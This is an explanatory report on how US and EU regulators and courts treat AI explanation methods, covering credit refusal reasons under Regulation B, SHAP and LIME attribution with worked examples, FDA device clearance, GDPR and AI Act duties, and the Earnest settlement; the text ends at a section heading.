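# Which AI explanation methods regulators and courts have accepted

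## What counts as an explanation and as acceptance

AI explanation methods are techniques for showing a person why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. Examples include a short list of reasons in a letter and a coloured overlay on an X-ray. Lenders, makers of medical devices, public bodies and parties to lawsuits present these explanations to officials and judges, who can block a product, fault a decision or keep evidence out of a trial. A regulator or court accepts an explanation when it treats it as sufficient for some legal purpose. Acceptance varies widely in strength, and people who write about the subject often mistake a weak form for a strong one.

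### One refused loan

Suppose a lender uses one machine-learning model to score car loan applications in both the United States and the European Union. The model gives one applicant a low score, and the lender refuses her a loan. At least four people could ask for an explanation of the model, and an answer that satisfies one of them might be useless to another.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rule on what a lender must tell an applicant it turns down for credit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Those reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. It does not have to explain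 how or why a reason counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable.

A bank examiner, who inspects how a bank manages its risks, would be much less interested in one applicant's file than in the model's record across thousands of loans. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the guidance that banks and examiners had used since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes checking a model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it for deterioration. For a loan model, that comparison is mostly a check of whether the borrowers it approved have repaid. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as an option that may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance,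 but they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew that agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance.

If the applicant sues, a judge may have to decide whether one side can show the jury an analysis the model produced. The judge considers mainly whether the analysis is reliable, and gives little weight to whether the applicant could understand it.

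The fourth person is a safety regulator. EU lawmakers classed the assessment of loan applications as "high-risk" in the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). A regulator enforcing that law would want documents about the whole system, covering what the provider built it to do, how the provider tested it, and what its users need to know to oversee it. A list of four reasons could not provide this information, and the full file would not tell the applicant why her application failed.

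### The legal settings

**US credit notices.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. It also requires them to give refused applicants their reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice, which makes a forbidden reason harder to hide. The CFPB carries out the Act through Regulation B and publishes official comments on how lenders should apply each provision. It amended the regulation heavily in 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes, including the end of liability for neutral practices that harm one group more than others, but none to the duty to give reasons.

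**FDA device review.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices of moderate or high risk, including software that reads scans, may be sold in the United States. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes. The maker of a high-risk device needs premarket approval and must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison to another device. The maker of a low- to moderate-risk device can use the 510(k) process by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. If no predicate exists for such a device, the maker files a De Novo request. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts say that sharing the basis of a device's output is valuable when that information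 is "available and easily understood". They offer this as good practice, and a maker can bring a device to market without following it.

**EU data protection law.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and it lets the person contest them. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in a dispute over an automated credit check. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reads the judgment as establishing a genuine right to an explanation. Lawmakers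 are now revising the GDPR. According to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *Digitaler Omnibus*, 2026), but the amendments were still only plans in mid-November.

**The EU AI Act** is closer to product safety law than to data protection law. The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Following harmonised standards makes this easier, because a system that meets these European technical standards is presumed to comply once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027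 for standalone high-risk systems, such as the loan model, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

**Expert evidence.** In US federal courts, the judge decides whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and a line of cases that began with *Daubert* in 1993. The party offering the testimony must show that it rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury can still disbelieve it. These rules leave a gap when a party offers a machine's output without an expert to vouch for it, so a committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707. The draft, reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the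 Rule 702 test to such output and exempt "basic scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the draft was published in August 2025 and that the supervising committee sent it back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

### Basic distinctions

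A loan applicant asks about one decision, while an examiner asks about the whole model, and the answers can differ. Income may be the most important factor across a lender's customers, even if a particular applicant was refused because of a recent bankruptcy. An explanation based only on the overall ranking of factors would give her the wrong reason.

Models also differ in whether they need a separate explanation. A traditional credit scorecard adds points for each fact about the applicant, so anyone with the card can see where she lost them. It is inherently interpretable, meaning that its own structure serves as the explanation. A model that combines hundreds of interacting variables cannot be read this way. Its owner has to run another method on it after training to get a post hoc explanation, which approximates or probes the model. Both the model and its post hoc explanation can be wrong.

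That second risk concerns fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Fidelity often conflicts with intelligibility, or whether the intended reader can understand the explanation. On credit, the CFPB has put more emphasis on fidelity and the EU court on intelligibility. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official comments on the notice rule, requires a lender to disclose the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The EU court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A complete algorithm has perfect fidelity, but few people refused credit could use it. Still, the court also required fidelity by insisting on the principles "actually applied", and the CFPB also considered intelligibility, since it thinks that more than four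 reasons are unlikely to help anyone.

Validating a system means testing whether its outputs are accurate, whether or not anyone can explain them. The loan model might predict default well for reasons no one at the bank can state, or give clear reasons for bad predictions. The US banking agencies use "validation" more broadly, to include the review of a model's design, but they still separate the two activities. They treat interpretability measures as part of assessing the design, and the comparison of predictions with real results as a separate exercise. People asked for an explanation often offer proof of accuracy instead. Some regulators and courts are satisfied with that, and for certain purposes they may be right.

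### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations given to an affected individual concern a single decision. Principal reasons are the short list of main factors that a US lender gives when it refuses credit. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, assign each input a share of one output. For example, a lender might attribute a third of an applicant's low score to missed payments. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have altered the result, such as the lender approving the loan if the applicant had earned €4,000 more a year.

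In medicine, an explanation may be a box or outline that imaging software draws around a suspected tumour, or a heat map laid over the scan to show which regions most influenced the output. Software that recommends a treatment may instead give the basis for its recommendation, including the patient data and clinical guidelines it used, so that a clinician can check the reasoning and disagree.

Other kinds of explanation describe the system as a whole. People who challenge a public body's automated decision sometimes ask for the formula or the source code. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation covering design, data and testing. Interpretability evidence is the newest kind of explanation and the furthest from legal use. Researchers study the internal computations of models, including the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models, and draw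 conclusions about their behaviour or aims.

### Levels of acceptance

A statement that regulators "accept" one of these methods could describe any of the first five situations below.

| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A law or rule names it | Lawmakers or an agency have written the method into a law, a rule or the official comments on a rule | The two ways of choosing principal reasons that the CFPB describes in its comments |
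| A court endorses it | Judges have treated it as sufficient, or as capable of being sufficient | The EU court's view that showing the effect of changed data "could" be appropriate |
| Official guidance names it | An agency has mentioned or recommended it without binding anyone | "Interpretability measures" in the 2026 banking guidance |
| An agency authorises a product containing it | The product may go on sale, and the explanation is one of its features | A cleared imaging device that displays a heat map |
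| People use it without recorded objection | No regulator or court is on record with a view either way | A lender that picks its reasons with an attribution method on which no agency has commented |
| A regulator or court rejects it | An authority has held it insufficient for a stated purpose | A missed qualifying score as the reason for refusing credit |

The levels differ in legal force. The EU court's interpretation binds national courts that face a similar issue, while a bank may disregard the 2026 guidance and answer only for the consequences. Even at the top of the table, a regulator can name a method without requiring it. The CFPB's comments describe two methods but let lenders use any other that produces substantially similar results. A lender with a complex model can rely on this allowance only if it can show that similarity.

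Whether an explanation is accepted also depends on its purpose. A second US statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. The CFPB states in its comments that disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty under the first statute to give specific reasons for the refusal.

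The levels of acceptance are easiest to confuse with medical devices. A company whose cleared device shows a heat map might advertise an "FDA-approved" explanation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a maker that gives the opposite impression has misbranded its product. If clearance is not approval of the device, it can hardly be approval of the heat map. To decide equivalence, FDA reviewers compare intended use and technology and, where the technology differs, look for data showing that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate. They could clear a device on the accuracy of its detections and give the heat map no weight. Loose use of "approved" is still common. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600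 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices, but the maker of a 510(k) device could not lawfully call it "approved". Even full premarket approval would not show that the FDA had accepted the explanation, because the FDA would still be judging the safety and effectiveness of the device.

The absence of a challenge is the weakest evidence that a method has been accepted. A method may go unchallenged because it works, or because the applicants who received its results never learned which method the lender used. Under the AI Act, the absence of a challenge is not yet evidence of acceptance for high-risk systems, because no provider has to comply with the high-risk rules before December 2027.

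## Ranked reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain their refusals for about fifty years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned discrimination only by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), usually called Circular 2022-03, quotes a federal appeals court that in 1983 called these notice provisions perhaps the most significant of the 1976 amendments.

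A lender ranks the factors that counted against the applicant and discloses the top ones as its reasons. For a traditional scorecard this takes only subtraction, and the CFPB describes two ways to do the subtraction in its official comments. No other explanation method has firmer acceptance in US credit law, but the two ways can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

### The duty to give reasons

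Under Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9), a lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored", in the words of the CFPB's comments. A lender that bases a refusal on a credit scoring system can disclose only factors in that system, and it cannot leave out a principal reason because the reason is embarrassing or hard to justify.

Many lenders combine a model with a human reviewer. The reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer turns her down, the lender must take the reasons from the officer's review, even if the model used the same facts. If her score falls in a grey band, where it neither passes nor fails, and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders also automatically refuse applicants because of a single fact, such as a past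 bankruptcy, and they must name that fact.

If a lender gives its reasons for refusing credit only on request, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender then has 30 days to reply, according to the sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

### Two methods and two answers

Both of the CFPB's methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of some other group:

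shortfall on a factor = the group's average score for that factor − the applicant's score for it

The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of a comparison group. The first method uses applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark as that group, and the second uses all applicants.

Suppose a lender scores an applicant on three things: credit utilisation (how much of her available credit she is using), the age of her accounts, and recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see her credit report). She needs 90 points to pass and scores 60.

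| | Utilisation | Account age | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 20 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Average of those just above the pass mark | 40 | 25 | 27 | 92 |
| **Shortfall, first method** | **20** | **10** | **2** | 32 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | 45 | 33 | 120 |
| **Shortfall, second method** | **22** | **30** | **8** | 60 |

The first method identifies utilisation as her main problem, and the second identifies account age. Both calculations are exact, but the first compares her with people who barely qualified for a loan, and the second compares her with all applicants. People who barely qualify tend to have fairly new accounts too, so account age does little to separate her from them. It separates her much more from the whole pool of applicants, many of whom have had accounts for years.

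With three factors, the disagreement may not matter much. A lender that discloses two reasons would give utilisation and account age under either method, and the comments do not require it to list them in any particular order. The disagreement matters more if the lender gives a single reason, or if the scorecard has fifteen factors and the lender gives only four, because a factor could then come first under one method and be left out under the other. The comments do not require the lender to tell the applicant which method it used.

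The comments also allow other methods with "substantially similar" results, but the CFPB does not define the phrase or set a test for it. A lender could run its own method and one of the official ones on a few thousand past refusals and count how often the top four reasons match, but the comments set no minimum number of matches. The allowance is fairly generous because the two official methods can disagree and a lender has to match only one of them.

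It still has limits. Suppose the scorecard awards at most 50 points for utilisation, 50 for account age and 65 for inquiries, and the lender ranks factors by how far the applicant fell below the maximum. Her shortfalls are now 30, 35 and 40, so inquiries come first, although both official methods put them last. One such result would not show that the lender's method is unacceptable, but if the method regularly ranked factors this differently, the lender would have trouble calling it substantially similar to either official method.

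All of this assumes that each factor has its own score to subtract. A lender whose model does not provide such scores has to get a figure for each factor by another method, such as SHAP.

### The second list on the form

If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant the key factors behind that score. The statute, as the CFPB (2024) quotes it in Circular 2023-03, defines these as "all relevant elements or reasons adversely affecting the credit score" and requires them to be listed in order of their importance to that score. The Act also covers employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's duty applies only to creditors.

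A lender's list of reasons for refusing credit can easily differ from the list of key factors behind the applicant's credit score. For example, a lender might refuse someone mainly because she changed jobs last month, while the key factors behind her score are two late payments and a nearly full credit card.

The CFPB's first sample form, C-1, has space for both the lender's reasons and the key factors in the applicant's credit score. It also includes a notice that the credit reporting agency played no part in the decision and cannot explain it. A careful reader could work out which list gives the lender's reasons, but someone skimming a rejection letter might well mistake the key factors for them, particularly because the key factors appear beside the score.

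### Reasons that fail

Form C-1 contains a checklist of 23 reasons, including "bankruptcy" and "length of residence", and a line for "other". A lender satisfies the duty to give reasons if it uses the form properly, but not if it ticks the closest box when the real reason is missing. In the CFPB's example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

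A lender could easily make this mistake with the applicant in the worked example. Neither utilisation nor account age is on the checklist. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" resembles high utilisation, but it compares her debts with her income, whereas utilisation compares them with her credit limits. A clerk who used the form without changing it could give her only one accurate reason, inquiries, which mattered least.

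A lender's reasons must also be specific. In Circular 2023-03 (September 2023), the CFPB applied this rule to lenders that use unusual data. It wrote that if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

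That second example resembles a 2008 complaint cited by the CFPB, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB also argued that precision matters more when a factor is surprising, because the factor's name may be the only information the applicant has.

Lawyers writing for the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor objected that the CFPB was asking for far more detail than its own forms contain. They argued that this treated alternative data and ordinary credit bureau data unequally. They also argued that the guidance had little to do with AI, since it would apply to any lender using data that the forms do not cover.

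The objection is stronger against the "purchasing history" example than against the profession example. The CFPB's sample letter for credit scoring includes "type of occupation" among its reasons, so a lender that named the applicant's profession would be giving about as much detail as the form does. That example asks for little more than the true factor. But "purchasing history" is roughly as specific as "type of occupation", and the CFPB considered it inadequate. The CFPB does seem to have asked for more there than its forms do, because "purchasing history" could cover almost anything a person has bought.

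### The withdrawn circulars

In its earlier Circular 2022-03, the CFPB considered lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the real reasons for a refusal. It concluded that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, that they cannot use an algorithm that prevents this, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. It added in a footnote that lenders using post hoc explanations must be able to validate them.

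The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). This had little legal effect, because circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements on lenders, and most of the content of these two came from texts that the agency did not withdraw.

| Position in the circulars | What supports it now |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones | The Act and section 1002.9(b)(2) |
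| Reasons must describe the factors actually scored | Official comments on section 1002.9 |
| Ticking the closest listed reason is not enough | Appendix C, comment 4 |
| A complex algorithm is no excuse | No separate provision, but neither section 1002.9 nor its comments exempt complex models |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | The general requirement of specificity, with no official example |

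Lenders gained most in the last row, because they can now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough without having to rebut a contrary federal document. The fourth row has changed less. To win on complexity, a lender would have to persuade a court to read an exception into a rule that contains none, and the comments already direct lenders to disclose the actual reasons.

Enforcement may have changed more than the law did. The CFPB wrote the circulars partly to guide other authorities that enforce the same statutes, including state attorneys general and banking regulators. Those authorities could still enforce the statutes after the CFPB withdrew the guidance, and one of them did so two months later.

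### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The allegations included discriminatory effects, automatic refusals based on immigration status, and inaccurate adverse action notices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The payment covered all the allegations, so it does not show what the notices alone would have cost.

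The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that employees who refused an application by hand picked one to three reasons for the notice from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about an applicant's education, including the type of degree, the school's rank and its Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often loans associated with a school go into default. Various versions of the menu did not cover all of these. When the real reason was missing, the employee allegedly chose another one, which made the notice inaccurate.

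Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out, without any insight into the underwriting model, why that model had refused the applicant.

The first of these failures had little to do with complex AI. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Such a scorecard is easy to read, but that did not help applicants if the menu had no entry for the factor that led to their denial. Even an inherently interpretable model can lead to a false notice if the software that writes the letter does not match the model.

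Under the settlement, Earnest must adopt policies with methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit underwriting. It must also be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice, which is more demanding than checking that its system usually picks the right reasons. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It can no longer use school rank or the Cohort Default Rate.

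The settlement is a limited precedent because Earnest denied the allegations, no court ruled on them, and the terms bind only Earnest. The document does not define "interpretable", so it is unclear whether a complex model with a good post hoc explanation would qualify. It also states that the attorney general is not approving Earnest's practices, and it forbids the company to suggest otherwise, even if it complies fully. Still, after the circulars were withdrawn, the state treated choosing a false but convenient reason as a violation of federal law, and it made its case without needing them.

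### The 2026 amendments

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026 and did not change section 1002.9 either time. The first rule appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. The amending text, at the end of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), revises four sections, on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special purpose credit programmes and lenders' tests of their own compliance. It does not change the official comments on section 1002.9. Under one of the revised comments, lenders must still notify people they turn down for a special purpose programme "as required by § 1002.9".

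The second rule, of 1 May, concerns the data that lenders collect and report about small-business lending. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders no longer have to include denial reasons in that data. Section 1002.9 still requires them to give reasons to the businesses they refuse.

The first rule does make the notices less useful in one respect, because it ended liability for neutral practices with unequal effects. A lender that uses a neutral factor now breaches the regulation only if the factor is a deliberate stand-in for a trait such as race. Massachusetts had alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal Act because it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Under the amended regulation, that effect would not be enough to show a violation. An accurate notice could still reveal that a lender was judging applicants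 by their school, but they would find it harder to bring a federal claim on that basis.

A court may overturn the amendments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026 over three protections that the CFPB had removed or narrowed (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The duty to give reasons should stand whichever side wins, because the CFPB did not amend it.

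### Whether the reasons help applicants

According to the CFPB's Circular 2022-03, Congress and the courts expected the notices to discourage discrimination, since lenders would know that they had to explain themselves, and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. The CFPB also cited the hope in a Senate report that the notices would increase competition among lenders.

The notices are probably most useful for exposing mistakes. An applicant who has never missed a payment but reads "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong. She learns from the sample form that she can get a free copy of her credit report and dispute any errors in it. She can do this without understanding the model, as long as the notice gives the true reason, so the accuracy rule is more valuable to her than extra detail.

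The case that notices help people get credit later is weaker. In its press release announcing the second circular, the CFPB (2023) asserted, without offering evidence, that giving reasons helps "improve consumers' chances for future credit".

The applicant with 60 points shows why it might often be untrue. If the lender uses the first method and gives only the top reason, she learns the problem was "credit utilisation". She might pay down her cards until she scores 40 on that factor, the average for people who barely passed. Her total would then be 80, and the lender would refuse her again. If the lender uses the second method, she learns the problem was "account age", which she can do little about except wait. She doesn't learn from either letter that she was 30 points short.

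The applicant may not know what change would help. Most people would guess that high utilisation is bad, but she cannot act on "type of occupation" unless she knows which occupations the lender prefers. Under European data protection law, a company may instead show how different data would have changed the result. Regulation B allows a US lender to add that her utilisation was too high, and by how much, but does not require either.

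## Feature attribution for complex credit models

A lender with a scorecard can find its reasons for a refusal by subtraction, because the card assigns points to each factor separately. Many machine-learning models don't. A gradient-boosted model, for example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and within a tree the effect of an applicant's debt may depend on the length of her credit history. The lender therefore has to work out how much each factor contributed before it can rank them.

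Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The main federal texts on credit notices and bank models do not approve either by name, so lenders have to rely largely on research into how well the methods work. That research favours some versions of SHAP, but also shows that two careful lenders could give the same applicant different reasons.

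### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a credit model, the players are facts about the applicant, and the amount to divide is the difference between her predicted risk and a typical prediction.

Suppose a model predicts default from two features, and an applicant has high debt and a thin credit file (little history of borrowing). Without either fact, the model would predict a 10% risk of default. Her debt alone would raise the prediction to 16%, and her thin file alone would raise it to 12%. Together, they raise it to 30%.

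Debt and a thin credit file together add 20 points to the applicant's risk. Debt alone adds 6 points and the thin file alone adds 2, so the other 12 appear only when she has both. Such joint effects make complex models hard to explain. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that finding reasons is straightforward when a model adds up separate effects, but not when features interact.

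SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Debt adds | Thin file adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| Thin file first | 30 − 12 = 18 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| **Average** | **12** | **8** |

Debt gets 12 points and the thin file gets 8, so debt is the main reason. The shares always add up to the full difference, here 20 points.

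The general formula does the same for any number of features, n:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, S is a set of other features already revealed, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The last bracket is what feature i adds to the prediction when it is revealed after S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty set. With two features, each fraction is one half, so debt's share is ½ × 6 + ½ × 18 = 12.

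The number of possible sets of features doubles with each added feature. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets, so software usually avoids evaluating every one.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills each gap with values from other people, called the reference group, and averages the resulting predictions. The 10% in the example is the model's average prediction for that group. Filling gaps this way can produce combinations of values that no real person could have, such as a card balance that has changed while the balance as a share of the limit has not. A lender can avoid this by replacing related fields together as one block.

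### Who the applicant is compared with

The example so far used all applicants as the reference group. If the lender uses only approved applicants, the model and the applicant's own prediction stay the same, but the other figures change:

| | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 10% | 5% |
| Only high debt known | 16% | 8% |
| Only thin file known | 12% | 15% |
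| Both known | 30% | 30% |
| **Debt's share** | **12 points** | **9 points** |
| **Thin file's share** | **8 points** | **16 points** |

Debt now adds 3 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 9. The thin file adds 10 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, for an average of 16, so it becomes the main reason. This could happen if approved applicants had longer credit files than applicants as a whole but also carried more debt, since her thin file would then stand out more and her debt less.

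The CFPB's two official methods for scorecards differ in a similar way, and its comments let lenders use either. Lenders have even more choice with complex models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. One version drew the 50 from across that whole group, and the other used the people in it whom the model's trees most often grouped with the applicant. Switching versions changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of refused applicants.

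Both versions seem to fit the CFPB's description of applicants "at or slightly above" the passing score, so a lender following the official comments closely could still have to choose between them. That choice mattered more than errors in the model. Because Sudjianto and Burakov had written the simulation, they knew every applicant's true risk. With the reference group held fixed, explanations of the trained model and of the true risks gave the same leading reason about 93% of the time.

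One applicant, chosen because her case was extreme, had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The broad group of applicants who narrowly passed also used 53% of their limits on average, so compared with them, her late payments explained her worse score and her card use contributed almost nothing. Everyone in the more similar group also had late payments but used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with that group, her card use was the main reason for her worse score.

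Both answers accurately describe a comparison, and the dispute is about which comparison a refusal letter should make. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the pass mark. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, so she needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. A comparison with an excellent borrower would not show her that. The Wells Fargo method allows a reference close to the pass mark, although its developers illustrated it with a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The argument is persuasive, but following it would not have helped in the simulation, where both groups were already close to the pass mark.

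A lender could also abuse this freedom by trying several reference groups and keeping the one that produced the least embarrassing reasons. A lender that chose the group and wrote down why before explaining any refusals would be harder to suspect of this.

### How LIME works

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates the complex model with a simple one that is meant to be accurate only for applications similar to the applicant's. The software creates many altered versions of her application, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to the versions that most resemble the original. It then fits the simple model, usually a linear one, to the results and uses it to estimate how strongly each feature affects the prediction.

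This works well if the complex model is roughly linear around the applicant, but badly when features interact. Suppose LIME treated the first set of figures in the example as results for altered applications, and gave almost all the weight to versions that changed only one feature. Removing her debt lowers the predicted default risk from 30% to 12%, and removing her thin file lowers it to 16%. A linear model would attribute 18 points to debt and 14 to the thin file, for a total of 32, although together they account for only 20. It would also predict a default risk of minus 2% for someone with neither problem.

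LIME also has practical weaknesses. It relies on sampling, so its explanations can vary between runs, and the user must choose how many features the simple model includes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used LIME and SHAP to look for unequal treatment, not to explain refusals, and found SHAP more stable.

### The official position

The CFPB's 2020 blog post *Innovation spotlight* was meant to encourage lenders to use AI. It described the agency's rules as flexible, since lenders do not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness or limit themselves to the reasons on the agency's sample forms. But it acknowledged that the example methods for choosing reasons dated from 1982, and that lenders might not know how to apply them to current models and explanation methods. The CFPB wanted to explore how accurate current explanation methods were,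 particularly for deep learning and for models that combine many smaller ones. It invited companies to work on these problems under its innovation policies, two of which could give them a legal safe harbour.

Two years later the CFPB was more cautious. In a footnote to Circular 2022-03, it wrote that post hoc explanations "approximate models", that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not describe a suitable test or say how accurate an explanation had to be. It also added a warning to the 2020 post, calling it an incomplete description of the law and referring readers to the circular.

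The archived post still includes that warning, although the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. For now, lenders have no federal statement specifically about validating post hoc explanations for credit notices. They still have to give accurate reasons, and they probably can't be confident of doing so without some kind of check.

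Bank supervisors issued interagency guidance in April 2026, accompanied by a Federal Reserve letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The agencies treat interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models as ways to check a model's "conceptual soundness".

The agencies do not name any particular measure in this guidance, so a bank might use SHAP to check whether a model relies on sensible factors, or instead compare the model's results with those of a simpler model. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine-learning models, including gradient-boosted models, but excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that used a large language model to assess applicants would therefore have to set the controls under its own governance practices.

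An interpretability measure that satisfied an examiner could still produce the wrong reasons for one applicant.

The guidance is more demanding about models that a bank buys. The agencies recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and monitor its results. This may be difficult for a bank that buys its explanations along with its model. More guidance may follow, since the OCC announced in April 2026 that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

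European supervisors have discussed specific techniques without approving them. A 2021 discussion paper from the European Banking Authority covered machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It included Shapley values among the available explanation tools and recommended that banks avoid complexity that does not significantly improve a model's predictions. That recommendation is a clearer preference for simplicity than the American agencies express. However, the paper was a request for comments and was not about letters to applicants.

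None of the American documents mentions SHAP or LIME. The endorsements come from people without official authority. Goodwin's *Interpretable Algorithms as a Potential Solution to CFPB's Guidance* (2024), a law firm's blog post, suggests that lenders could use either method to reduce their risk of violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also says LIME gives the probability that a factor such as income caused a refusal. LIME's weights are not probabilities, so a lender that relied on this description would misinterpret its results.

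The CFPB's comments do not mention attribution methods, so a lender that uses SHAP would have to rely on the comment that allows methods with "substantially similar" results.

### The FinRegLab tests

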